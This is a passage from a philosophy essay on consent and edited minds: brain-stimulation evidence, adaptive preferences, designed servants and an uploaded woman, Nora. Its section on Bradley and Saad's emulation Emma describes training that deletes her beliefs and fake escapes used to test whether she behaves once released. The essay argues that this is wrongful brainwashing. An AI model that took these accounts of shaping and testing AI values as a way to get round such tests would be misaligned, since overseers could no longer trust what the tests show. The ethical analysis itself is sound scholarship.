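Memorable cases like the Dutch patient's can seem more typical than they are. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen complained that the ethics of brain science had come to treat personality change from stimulation as an "unchallenged narrative". They reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found a growing number of theoretical papers about such changes but very little primary evidence for them. If the fear of personality change is unfounded, it could put patients off an operation that would help them. Other ethicists replied that the shortage of evidence reflects how difficult the subject is to study and doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about.

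The shortage has persisted. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review of the previous ten years, included 77 publications. Of these, 65 were reviews, commentaries and similar texts, ten were interview studies, and only two reported quantitative data.

The newest studies of Parkinson's patients are small. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 patients with stimulators, and a close relative of each, how the patient had changed since treatment began. Twelve patients thought they had become less outgoing, and 14 relatives thought the patient had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, but their relatives were more inclined to report the opposite.

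That disagreement is a reason not to rely on patients' own reports of how they have changed, though relatives have their own reasons for seeing a difference. The study had no untreated comparison group, so it can't show that stimulation caused the changes. Another 15 patients, who received their medication through a pump and had no stimulator, also reported changes.

Arten and Hamdan (2025), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, did include comparison groups. They tested 23 patients who had stimulators as well as medication, 23 who had medication alone, and 23 people without Parkinson's. The patients with stimulators scored lower on extraversion than those on medication alone, averaging 23.0 against 27.6. The two patient groups did not differ significantly on the other four traits. Arten and Hamdan conclude that stimulation had no significant effect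 on personality, which does not fit the extraversion result well. But that result is also hard to interpret, because nobody tested these patients before their operations, and those with stimulators had been ill for about twice as long, 17 years on average compared with just under nine.

The length of the illness matters because Parkinson's disease can itself change a person. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams*, a reply to Gilbert and his co-authors, explains that the disease affects parts of the brain involved in emotion, motivation and judgement. Some effects of stimulation are better established. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a 2024 review, lists mania and its milder form among the most common psychiatric disorders reported after stimulation of that area, where the Dutch patient had his electrodes. *Complications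 and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* describes changes in personality or identity as unusual in people treated for psychiatric illness, and typically mild and temporary.

Large personality changes after brain stimulation seem to be uncommon, and there is no reliable figure for small ones. The questionnaires measure traits such as sociability, and someone can become much quieter without caring any less about her freedom, so even a better figure wouldn't show how often stimulation changes people's values.

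### Treatment and editing

The operator might compare himself to a neurologist. Both change a person's brain and behaviour, and she may be pleased with the result. She also depends on them in a similar way. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) point out in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, an article on the ethics of deep brain stimulation in psychiatry, that patients can always stop taking tablets or ignore a therapist's advice, but largely need a doctor to adjust a stimulator.

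But the neurologist is trying to help his patient. If stimulation changes the values of someone with Parkinson's, that is a side effect he would avoid if he could still stop the tremor. The operator changes Nora's values on purpose, because he wants a servant. Stimulation patients have also normally agreed to the operation, whereas Nora refused the contract and nobody asked her about the edit.

These differences matter on Enoch's view that injustice can spoil a preference. If a competent patient agrees to treatment that happens to change his wishes, nobody has wronged him, so any reason to doubt the new wishes must be something other than injustice, as with the disk fault. The Dutch patient's doctors doubted his manic wishes because he was incompetent, and they would have been right to do so whoever or whatever had caused the mania.

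Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert argue that a change in someone's values, habits and idea of himself isn't necessarily bad, since most people go through one at some point, for instance after a divorce or the death of a spouse. They think the important question is whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. An illness such as anorexia or obsessive-compulsive disorder may already have distorted who he is, in which case treatment may restore something. A 2017 study that interviewed 18 patients with stimulators for obsessive-compulsive disorder refers to this possibility in its title, *Becoming more oneself?*

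Edited Nora would certainly call her own change liberating. But a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder has usually wanted to be rid of his compulsions since before treatment, and that earlier wish supports his gratitude afterwards. Nora's approval lacks that support because, before the edit, she had never asked to be made less independent.

Brain stimulation has dismayed some Parkinson's patients. Richter quotes one who said "I feel like a robot" and another who said "I feel like an electric doll". He argues that a person can feel cut off from her own actions only if she still has an autonomous self. If he is right, these complaints are somewhat reassuring, because they show that such a self remains. Edited Nora has no such complaint, but the edit may have removed the part of her that would have made it.

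### Judging a condition from inside and outside

Illness can change what people value without anyone touching their brains. Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* discusses the "disability paradox". Disabled people report welfare as high as other people's, and sometimes higher, yet many people without disabilities think becoming disabled is one of the worst things that could happen to them. Many disabled people also refuse cures that doctors offer.

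Disabled people who say they are satisfied may know more about their own lives than others do, or they may be like the fox who stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach. Begon is wary of assuming the latter, because it lets everyone else keep their prejudices by discounting what an already mistreated group says. But she doesn't think we should take all reports of satisfaction at face value either, since we would then miss any injustice that its victims had learned to accept.

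If ignorance explained the whole disagreement, people who had recovered from a condition should side with those who still have it. Dylan Smith, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested something close to this in *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006). A colostomy is a surgical opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Some patients keep it for life, and others later have it reversed. The researchers compared how current patients, former patients and the public rated life with a colostomy. The ratings were "utilities", which measure how good or bad a state of health is. Researchers often obtain them by asking people how much of their remaining life they would give up to avoid that state.

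Former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. They had used the bag every day, so they had experience that the public lacked. They may have remembered it as worse than it was, as the study's title suggests. Current patients may also have adjusted their standards, or been reluctant to rate their own lives badly. We can't tell from the comparison alone which group is right.

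*Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and others, 2009) followed people who had recently had the operation. Those who expected to keep the colostomy permanently became more satisfied with their lives over the following months, but those who expected surgeons to reverse it did not. Hope seems to have kept the second group from adjusting, roughly as Elster's account of the fox would predict, though those who did adjust were probably better off for it.

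Suppose a court restored edited Nora's old values and let her keep her memories of a year in service. She would be rather like a former patient. She would remember having been happy but would probably still call the year dreadful. Her owner would say she was misremembering, and her friends would say she had come to her senses. The colostomy studies suggest some caution here, because people who leave a condition can judge it more harshly than those still in it, even without any editing.

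Begon thinks we should ask what we want to use someone's testimony for, because a person may be a good judge of her own well-being but a poor judge of what justice entitles her to, or the other way round. She distinguishes two overlapping kinds of adaptive preference. Well-being adaptive preferences come from a faulty process, such as the fox's self-deception, and make a person a less reliable authority on her own good. Justice adaptive preferences are a poor guide to what a person is owed, but may be rational. In one of Begon's examples, a woman chooses genital cutting because she needs it to marry, and needs to marry to have any economic security. She may have reasoned well, but her choice doesn't show that her society treats her fairly.

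This distinction helps with the case of edited Nora. A court could believe her when she says she enjoys her life and still refuse to let her indifference to freedom decide whether uploads have a right to leave their employers. The owner can't show that her indifference should decide that question just by producing more evidence that she is happy.

### The pill

Someone who adapts to a colostomy usually still loves the same people. In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would change what he cared about. In his example, he is married to Sam, committed to particular friends and family, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would immediately remove these attachments and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He would be more satisfied over his whole life than if he hadn't taken it.

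If welfare is just the total satisfaction of a person's desires, the pill is good for him, and anyone who forced it on him would benefit him. Derek Parfit made a similar objection to such theories in 1984. In his example, I inject you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The drug gives you no pleasure, and I make sure that you never run out. You didn't want to be an addict, and you may always regret it, but you now satisfy an intense desire every day. If we simply add up satisfied desires, I have made your life better.

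John Rawls complained that views like this turn us into "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty if doing so promises more satisfaction overall. Nora wasn't like that, but some people may be, and it is hard to say why they shouldn't take the pill.

One could reply that people are often wrong about what is good for them. A young smoker, for example, may give too little weight to what he will want at sixty. But he will probably have those wishes whatever he does now. The wishes the pill creates will exist only if Arneson takes it, so if he refuses, he is not neglecting any wishes he will later have.

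Arneson himself concluded that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for his sake. This avoids counting the pill as a benefit, but it also seems to imply that we would have no reason, for his sake, to warn him beforehand. Most people would warn him, and would think they were doing it for his sake.

A moral rule against forcing pills on people would condemn Nora's operator while allowing that the edit might have been good for her. But he seems to have harmed her. A view that Krister Bykvist and others have discussed can explain why. According to it, satisfying people's existing preferences benefits them, but giving them new preferences and then satisfying those does not in itself benefit them. The edit frustrated nearly everything the original Nora wanted for herself, and on this view the satisfactions it created can't make up for that.

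This may seem too strict, since parents surely do a child good by getting her interested in music. But the child may already have been disposed to enjoy music, in which case her parents helped her find that out. She also already wanted not to be bored, and music helped with that. If Nora had had a hidden disposition to enjoy bondage, the operator could have offered her a week's trial instead of editing her. A more serious difficulty is saying exactly which preferences count. They can't just be the ones a person will have if nobody steps in, because a friend who is about to swallow the pill by mistake would then have the preferences it gives her.

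A more moderate view would count the new satisfactions, but give them less weight the more of the person the change had removed. An edit that only gave Nora a liking for service might then do her some good, but one that replaced most of what she cared about would have to make her enormously happier to benefit her overall.

These arguments are about whether to take the pill, but edited Nora has in effect already taken it. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from one point in time and bad for her from another. After an experience transforms what a person values, the things she now values may be better for her than the things she no longer cares about. But from her position before the experience, a different change might still have been better for her. Terlazzo argues that this holds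 for all the main theories of well-being.

So the edit may have been a disaster for the Nora who refused the contract, while edited Nora may now be better off serving than living a free life that would seem empty to her. This sounds right, and it explains why people's intuitions about her welfare are so unstable, since they may be judging it sometimes from before the edit and sometimes from after.

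In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey argues that adaptive preferences matter less to moral theory than philosophers have thought. On this approach, calling edited Nora's preference adaptive, or manufactured, doesn't tell us whether satisfying it is good for her. To find out, we have to work out what makes anyone's life go well and apply the answer to her.

This doesn't commit Dorsey to approving of the pill. In a 2019 article he describes Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the last remaining tests. She could instead take a pill that would make her prefer to stay a pilot on Earth. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent by comparison, and that she owes it to herself to become an astronaut. One can agree with him and still think that life as a pilot would suit her very well once she had taken the pill.

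Terlazzo and Dorsey could therefore both say that the edit was bad for Nora and that her work is now good for her. When the operator was deciding whether to edit her, she had only her original wishes, so he couldn't justify the edit by the pleasure of someone who would exist only if he went ahead. A court deciding what to do a year later must consider her current wishes, whatever weight it gives to her earlier ones, as doctors sometimes must for a patient with dementia.

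If the court restored her old values against her will, it would be like giving Arneson a second pill to bring back his love for Sam. He would have been grateful for the first pill until he took the second, and then grateful for the second. She would probably thank the judge afterwards, but she also thanked the operator. Each change produces someone who approves of it, so the court can't use her gratitude to judge whether it has done her any good.

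## Servants made to order and an emulation trained to obey

The case would be easier for the court if the servant had wanted to serve from the start, because she would have no earlier values to restore. Nora's operator might welcome a comparison with such a servant if he regards edited Nora as a new person. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended creating people who want to serve, though not in cases like Nora's.

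### The Person-o-Matic

In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic that makes an artificial person at the push of a button. It can build her from metal and plastic or grow her from synthetic DNA, and the customer chooses her built-in likes and dislikes. She is a person in the full moral sense, so it may be wrong to press some of the buttons.

Petersen begins with buttons on the machine that make people much like the rest of us, which seems no worse than conceiving a child by in vitro fertilisation. Other buttons make people who take unusual pleasure in mathematics, who like nothing better than helping others, or who love doing laundry or running a clean sewage plant. He points out that natural selection might one day produce humans with an unusual love of mathematics or of helping. Parents would not wrong such a child by having it, and the child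 would be as free as anyone. The machine could make an exact duplicate of the child, and Petersen finds it hard to believe that only one of two identical people is free just because they began differently. He then argues that if a built-in passion for sculpture leaves someone free, an equally strong passion for laundry should too.

Petersen first set out this position in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), where he is strongly inclined to deny that anyone can own a person, whatever she is made of. A family might pay to bring a laundry robot into existence, much as people pay an obstetrician, but the robot would be free to leave. If it reasoned itself out of its love of laundry, forcing it to carry on would be slavery. His argument therefore justifies, at most, giving a made-to-order servant the wish to serve. It doesn't justify holding her to a contract she has no right to leave.

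Many people find even that repulsive when the servants are human, like the Deltas in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a caste bred and conditioned for menial work. Petersen sympathises with them but finds the feeling hard to justify. A Kantian might object that customers use the laundry person as a mere means. But doing laundry is her own end, and customers respect that end by letting her do it, while she serves theirs. An Aristotelian might object that engineering takes human beings away from their natural way of flourishing. That might explain what is wrong with making Deltas, but a robot has no natural way of life to lose.

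Petersen takes more seriously the complaint that a person designed to love doing laundry has a poor life. Mill said it was better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and someone who could have loved philosophy but loves laundry instead seems rather like the fool. Petersen replies that the laundry person could never have loved philosophy, because a person who did would have been somebody else.

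### The servant who would otherwise not exist

This reply relies on the nonidentity problem, a puzzle best known from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The argument has four steps.

1. Pressing a button harms someone only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. If the customer had not pressed the laundry button, the laundry person would never have existed. Pressing the sculptor button would have made a different person.
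3. She enjoys her life, so it is no worse for her than never existing.
4. So pressing the button doesn't harm her, and if it harms nobody else, it isn't wrong.

Petersen knows that this kind of reasoning has awkward results. In "Rumpelstiltskin", a miller's daughter promises her first child to Rumpelstiltskin in return for help that leads to her marrying the king. Without the promise she would have had a different first child, or none, so it seems the promise can't have harmed the child she promised. One way to avoid this result is to say that it is wrong to create a person with a worse life when one could create a person with a better life instead, even if this harms nobody in particular.

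Petersen finds that plausible, but it rules out only pressing the laundry button instead of the sculptor button, and a customer might press both. He thinks it is permissible to add a contented but limited life to the world, because otherwise we ought to prevent animals from being born. He admits that this leads towards what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, and he has no solution. According to that conclusion, for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

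Bales rejects the fourth step. If a husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table, because he thinks she should eat something healthier, he wrongs her by overriding her choice even if she ends up no worse off. Bales also uses Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. This seems plainly wrong, even if the child's life is better than no life at all. To explain why, Bales borrows the idea that we wrong someone by creating her if we give her a life without one of the central goods that flourishing requires. He takes autonomy to be one of those goods.

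Kavka's example shows that an owner can't excuse himself just by pointing out that his servant would not otherwise exist. But we naturally imagine Kavka's child hating slavery, whereas the laundry person loves her work and is free to leave it. The comparison counts against her maker only if she, too, lacks autonomy.

### What might be wrong with making her

Mark Walker, whom Petersen quotes, imagines the Mary Poppins 3000, a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after your children. It comes straight from the assembly line and begs to do so. Walker calls it a "happy slave" because its makers have robbed it of the ability to decide on its own plan of life. Petersen answers that everyone starts life with built-in desires, and that the nanny can reflect on its desires as well as we can on ours. Walker therefore needs to explain why influence from a factory is worse than influence from genes.

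The difference may lie in the makers' attitude. In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, Chomanski (2023) lists several objections to building servile people. His own objection is that the programmers show the vice of manipulativeness, which is being too ready to arrange things so that others act as one wants. Programmers who give someone an overwhelming desire to serve treat the choice of her career as theirs to make. Chomanski nevertheless argues that the state shouldn't make building such people a crime, except perhaps when they are extremely servile.

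This seems a fair criticism of the programmers, but it doesn't show that their servant can't consent. An aunt who seats the same two guests together at every dinner for a year may be just as manipulative, but if they marry, their marriage is still valid.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, object to the values such a servant is given. They discuss a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that comes to a restaurant table, recommends its own rump and looks forward to killing itself for the diners. When one diner, Arthur, is horrified, his friends point out that he usually eats cows that never agreed to it. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame the cow's makers, who gave it a mind equal to Arthur's but made it value its life less than his dinner. They argue that anyone who designs a being with human moral status should give it a proper appreciation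 of its own worth.

Schwitzgebel and Garza find another of their cases harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft that wakes up in orbit and immediately sets off on a three-day scientific mission into the Sun. It knows that its makers designed it to want this, joyfully approves, and will die in ecstasy. A passionate scientist might give her life for the same discoveries, so Sun Probe doesn't obviously lack self-respect. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, encounters other ways of living, and eventually chooses the same mission for the same reasons. They think Second Probe chooses more autonomously because it had time to explore other values. They conclude that any being with a humanlike capacity to reflect on its values should have a real opportunity, over time, to discover others and change its mind.

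If they are right, a servant made to order can't give good consent on her first day, however sincere she is. Schwitzgebel and Garza say it is unclear whether the cow can properly consent, because it never had a chance to learn whether it might care about something else. Petersen could reply that identical people must be equally free. The two probes have different memories, but an engineer could remove that difference by giving Sun Probe a false childhood. Anyone who still trusted Second Probe's choice more would be relying on its history alone, as Mele does when he distinguishes Beth from Ann.

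Bales objects that a servant's desires are derivative. She wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. If she has to find out what somebody else wants before she can want anything, she is hardly governing herself. He thinks she is worse off in this respect than Hill's deferential wife, who keeps many wishes of her own. Schwitzgebel and Garza make a similar point with Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler who adopts every preference of his master, Bertie Wooster. If Wooster irrationally chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, Jeeves must adopt the same preferences. If Wooster dies, Jeeves has to reorganise everything he cares about, but Wooster would not have to do so if he lost Jeeves.

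The objection is strong against Robo-Jeeves but weaker against the laundry person, who would like clean sheets even if nobody else did. Petersen compares her to a retriever, which loves fetching because people bred it to. Bales replies that a labrador has many desires that don't depend on human wishes, and often wants to fetch long after its owner has had enough. He also objects that if a person wants nothing except laundry because her makers found that desire useful, they have treated her as a tool, and that she has no other desires that could lead her to give up the ones they chose.

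Bales concludes that there are strong reasons against making such servants, but he does not claim that it is always wrong. He worries that he may be judging unfamiliar minds by human standards. Petersen sometimes still feels that there is "something ethically fishy here".

### When somebody was there first

Bales and Petersen both exclude cases like Nora's. Bales limits his argument to servants who come into existence wanting to serve, and sets aside those who acquire the wish through "brainwashing that overwrites earlier desires". He says AI systems may go through something like this if training changes their desires, but treats that as a separate issue. Petersen thinks it is uncontroversially wrong to give an existing person servile desires that she would have opposed, so he would condemn an operator who cited him to defend doing this.

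Most of Petersen's defences also fail when the servant is made from an existing person. The nonidentity argument fails if edited Nora is the same person as before, since without the edit she would still have existed, with the values that made her refuse. If she is a new person, the argument may show that the operator didn't harm her, but he still destroyed or suspended the original Nora. He also can't claim that he only added a contented life to the world, because he made his servant out of the woman who refused. Serving is now one of edited Nora's own ends, and her owner respects it, but the operator edited her in order to defeat the ends she had before.

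The operator could partly restore his defence by leaving Nora running and free, copying her, and editing the copy before switching it on. Nobody would then lose her freedom, and the servant might exist only because of the edit, as the laundry person exists only because of the button. Nora could still complain that he had used her memories and skills to build a servant after she had refused to be one. The servant would also wake up remembering that refusal. If the servant is a continuation of Nora, he has overridden her will, so his defence depends on an unsettled question about personal identity.

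The argument from duplicates is the strongest. Like Frankfurt's theory, it suggests that edited Nora is as free as someone who came to the same values naturally. The operator might admit that the edit was a terrible wrong and still say that her consent afterwards was valid.

One of Chomanski's examples gives a reason to resist this. A professor wants a gifted student to become his intellectual heir. In one version he gives her slanted career advice, and in another he slips a mind-control pill into her water. Both leave her with an overwhelming desire to do a doctorate in philosophy. Chomanski thinks the pill is worse, because the advice exploits a weakness in her reasoning while the pill overrides capacities she developed independently of the professor. He thinks the pill would still be worse if it improved her critical thinking and the professor then persuaded her, so the wrong can't just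 be that it damages her mind. He adds that programmers can't do this to a new mind, because it has no capacities yet to override.

If the professor then got the student to sign over the rights to her future work, he could not rely on her signature, just as the clinic could not keep the donation from the patient whose stimulator the doctor had turned up. He could not rely on it even if another student, who had the same passion but had taken no pill, could validly sign the same agreement.

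### Emma

Bradley and Saad describe an emulation who falls somewhere between the laundry person and Nora. In their story, a company called OpenMind makes Emma from brain scans of thousands of volunteers, setting many of her parameters to averages across their brains. At first she is so incoherent that she can hardly have beliefs or desires. Engineers adjust her by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years. She passes through a stage like dreaming or psychosis before she can think clearly.

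By then she is saying that she would prefer to leave the research centre. When she starts to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. An automated process removes other unwanted patterns of thought, partly by making them stressful or frightening until she stops having them. OpenMind also gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. By the end she deeply holds the values that the company wants and feels that they are authentically hers. Bradley and Saad use this case to illustrate possible wrongs and don't predict that a typical emulation would go through all of it.

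Emma was made from an average of several volunteers' brain scans, so there is no single original person to ask what she really wants. The volunteers agreed to be scanned, but an average of their brains need not have the average of their opinions. This helps OpenMind a little, since it hasn't betrayed any particular donor's settled values. But once Emma could think clearly, she was somebody, and she asked to leave. Bradley and Saad therefore reject the comparison with the Person-o-Matic. OpenMind can't write Emma's values in at the start, so it has to shape them through long training.

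They call this training brainwashing because it deliberately and systematically manipulates Emma's beliefs and goals. A pupil who thinks that teachers have too much power can listen to the arguments against her view and remain unconvinced, whereas Emma stops believing what she believed, so comparing the training to schooling doesn't help OpenMind. Emma's feeling that her values are authentic doesn't help either, because the same training produced that feeling.

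Bradley and Saad also think that OpenMind exploits her. She works without pay, and the engineers have an obvious reason to make her selfless and hard-working. Paying her the market rate would be an improvement, but she has had no real chance to look for other work, she can't easily access the money, and the company controls her completely. Slaves and prisoners may likewise be better off with wages and still be exploited.

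Giving Emma large amounts of pleasure wouldn't make up for the wrong done to her either. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's remark that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. Being kind to the version of Emma it kept also can't make up for what OpenMind did to the versions it deleted.

### Asking Emma to agree

OpenMind might try to answer these complaints by getting Emma's consent. Bradley and Saad think this is unpromising, first because of what they call a start-up problem. The training is supposed to make Emma willing, so it has to begin before she is. At that point, either nobody is there who can consent or Emma objects. Her agreement at the end comes too late to authorise the training that produced it.

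Parents face a similar problem, because no child agrees in advance to the upbringing that forms her values. But we let parents make these choices on the understanding that they will act for the child's good and that she will eventually make her own. OpenMind trains Emma mainly for the benefit of others and has no plan to let her make her own choices. Nora's operator has even less excuse, because he could have asked Nora, a competent adult, whether she agreed to the edit, and he had good reason to expect her to refuse.

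Emma also lacks the information she needs to consent. OpenMind sometimes makes her think she has already escaped, to test whether she will behave after her release, and once she is released it has reason to keep her unsure whether she is still in a test. People can consent to some ignorance, as a volunteer in a drug trial does when she agrees not to know whether she is getting the placebo. But the volunteer agrees before the trial starts, and Emma never had that opportunity. If OpenMind told her everything afterwards, she would be in the same position as edited Nora, who knows all the facts but judges them by values that somebody else chose.

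Bradley and Saad add that OpenMind needs unusually good evidence of consent. Doctors require much stronger evidence from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having a routine procedure for her own benefit. Emma's training would ordinarily do a person severe harm, and it isn't mainly for her benefit. OpenMind's evidence is that she says she is willing, which it trained her to say. If a surgeon suspected that the recipient's family had hypnotised a kidney donor, hearing the donor sound even more eager would hardly reassure the surgeon. The same standard should apply to Nora's signature, since she is giving up more than a kidney and her owner gets most of the benefit.

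Emma's mind changes drastically during training, so even good consent at one stage doesn't guarantee that she still agrees at the next. Bradley and Saad argue similarly that if she is given values that approve of her treatment, she should be free to reflect on them, and that treatment that had been acceptable could become wrong if she came to reject those values. OpenMind's precaution against reflection makes her less likely to reach the point of rejecting them.

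The company could also keep Emma's consent from lapsing by restarting her. It already returns her to earlier states to keep her productive, and it could return her every evening to her state on the morning she agreed. Every Emma who worked would then have just agreed, but none would have time to reconsider, so their not withdrawing consent would mean very little.

OpenMind might stop appealing to consent and argue that an untrained Emma would endanger everyone. Bradley and Saad are sceptical, partly because the company created the danger. If the argument succeeded, it would justify training her as an epidemic can justify quarantine, whether or not she agreed. It wouldn't show that she had agreed to work for anybody, and it wouldn't apply to Nora, who was never a danger to anyone.

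### Copying only the willing

Returning Emma to the morning she said yes selects which version of her does the work, without changing what she thinks at that moment. An owner could also select from the start, by interviewing a great many people and copying only the few who would gladly serve for life.

Economists have disagreed about which people employers would copy. Robin Hanson predicted in *The Age of Em* (2016) that most emulations would be copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people, because an employer could copy one good worker as often as he liked. Bryan Caplan asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with little life of their own who would serve without complaint. Hanson replied, roughly, that such people aren't generally the most productive.

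Their disagreement affects how tempted owners would be to edit people. If Caplan is right, owners could find as many willing servants as they needed and would have little reason to edit someone like Nora. If Hanson is right, the best surgeon might be a woman who would never agree to serve, and an owner who wanted her skill in a docile servant would have to edit her.

Selection can also go much further than ordinary hiring. Carl Shulman's 2010 paper on emulations and "superorganisms" considers groups of copies that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. An owner could produce such a group by testing copies for loyalty, multiplying the ones that passed, and returning them to saved states before their values drifted. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a worker who might result. He wakes rested after a holiday, remembers a rousing speech, and can't wait to do his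 best for his employer. He will cease to exist at the end of the working day, but this doesn't trouble him much, because his employer wouldn't have selected him if it did.

Suppose an owner finds Ines, who has thought for years that a life of service would suit her. Her consent is better than edited Nora's in several ways. Nobody wronged her to produce the wish, and like Second Probe she had time to consider other lives. Her answer also determined whether she would serve. If she had refused, the owner would have interviewed someone else, whereas Nora's refusal led the operator to edit her.

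An owner who selects people for saying yes doesn't thereby learn why they say it. Suppose that out of every million people, two would accept lifelong service because it suits them, and eight would accept because years of abuse have taught them that they deserve nothing better. If the owner took everyone who said yes, four in five of them would have given suspect consent, and he could then copy any one of them a million times. He didn't abuse anybody, but on Enoch's view a preference can lack authority because of an injustice someone else committed. The owner would need to ask about their pasts as well as their wishes.

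He should also ask each copy, which would take little effort. Each copy of Ines remembers agreeing and would probably agree again, so relying on her earlier answer is much easier to justify than relying on a stranger's. But she may have found it easy to agree that copies of her would serve for life, and may feel differently when she wakes up as one.

Selection looks much worse when the owner chooses between states of the same person. Suppose Nora's operator never edits her, but starts many copies from her snapshot and offers each one the contract when she is in a different mood, perhaps lonely, shaken by bad news or elated after a holiday. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of signing, independently of the others, he has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one signature from a thousand copies, and more than a 99 per cent chance from five thousand. He then copies the woman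 who signed and deletes the rest. He hasn't altered anyone's values, but he has ignored thousands of refusals from other copies of Nora.

He could go further and make small random changes to each copy, keep the ones that seem slightly more willing, and repeat this until one of them signs. No single change would be aimed at making her obedient, but the result could be the same as if he had edited her deliberately. OpenMind's trial and error with Emma is fairly similar. So it isn't enough for an owner to say that he selected his servants and didn't edit them, because we also need to know what he did when someone refused.

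Ines's consent is better than edited Nora's because her owner would have accepted a refusal. To keep that advantage after she signs, he has to let her and her copies live long enough to change their minds, and drop the clause that stops them from leaving if they do. If he has chosen as well as he thinks, he should lose very little by dropping it, since he would need it only to keep people who no longer wanted to serve him.

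## An original who agreed beforehand to be edited

An owner who can't find anyone like Ines could ask Nora to let him turn her into such a person. Suppose that Nora, still unedited, reads the contract and doesn't want to do the work. But ambition has never made her happy, and she envies people who are content to be useful. She signs a request for the operator to alter her until she likes serving and then hold her to the contract for life. He does so, and a year later the edited Nora is delighted.

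Her request isn't manufactured consent, because the operator altered nothing until he had it.

### Where the permission comes from

In this version, edited Nora approves of the edit, just as she did when the operator edited her by force. Her approval didn't excuse him then, so it can't excuse him now. Only the request to be edited could excuse him.

A smoker might ask a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust him. Suppose it works, but he misses standing outside with his friends and wishes he had never asked. The hypnotist still did nothing wrong, because he asked her to. If she had hypnotised him without asking, she would have wronged him even if he was grateful afterwards.

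Edited Nora's approval is some evidence that the operator made the changes the original Nora requested. If edited Nora hated her work, he would have broken the terms of that request. But confirming that he kept to the terms doesn't add to the permission the original Nora gave him.

The request also means that edited Nora's wish to serve may be her own. Mele makes an exception for people who arrange for someone to bypass their thinking. Christman's test depends on whether she would have resisted the change, and she wouldn't have. On Enoch's view, no injustice undermines the preference if she made the request freely.

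However, she asked for both an edit and a lifetime of service, and she may have the authority to permit the edit but not to commit herself to the service.

### The Russian and his wife

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

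In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document. Ordinarily, a person of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him. A man who made you promise never to give him cigarettes can't release you by begging for one, but Parfit puts this down to addiction clouding the man's judgement. The Russian has become cynical, but his judgement is sound. Parfit suggests that his wife might still feel bound if she thinks that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that the man now asking is only his later self.

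This way of talking comes from a theory of personal identity. Parfit thought that what matters in a person's survival is a set of connections between different times in her life, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. These connections can be strong or weak, so we may sometimes describe a life more accurately as a series of selves, much as historians divide the history of a nation into periods. He claimed only that the theory makes the wife's attitude more plausible, not that it proves her right.

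The Russian distrusts the man he may become and takes precautions against him, whereas Nora chooses the woman she will become, partly because that woman won't object. The Russian's wife has to decide between his younger and older selves, who want different things. Nora's owner never faces that choice, because edited Nora wants exactly what the original asked for. This is easier for him, but it removes a safeguard. If the older Russian protests, his wife at least has to consider whether the arrangement is still right.

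Parfit also noticed an asymmetry that counts against Nora's request. A promise to help you and all your later selves can survive any change in you, but a promise that I and all my later selves will help you plausibly binds only my present self. So if the edit is drastic enough to produce a later self, the original Nora may have had no authority to commit that self to anything. Her request also goes further than the Russian's, since he gave away only land and his later self was still free to leave.

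Courts sometimes reason in a similar way. In some American disputes over frozen embryos and surrogacy, judges have refused to hold people to earlier agreements, on the assumption that a person may have changed too much since she agreed. They don't usually make this exception for ordinary contracts, such as the purchase of a car. If decisions about parenthood are personal enough to justify the exception, a decision about whether to belong to someone must be too.

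### Ulysses contracts

Psychiatric patients can sometimes take a precaution like the Russian's. People with bipolar disorder may be well for long periods and then have episodes of mania or depression in which they refuse treatment. In a self-binding directive, a patient who is well consents in advance to compulsory care during a crisis. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after Homer's hero (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens sing and survive, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be let go.

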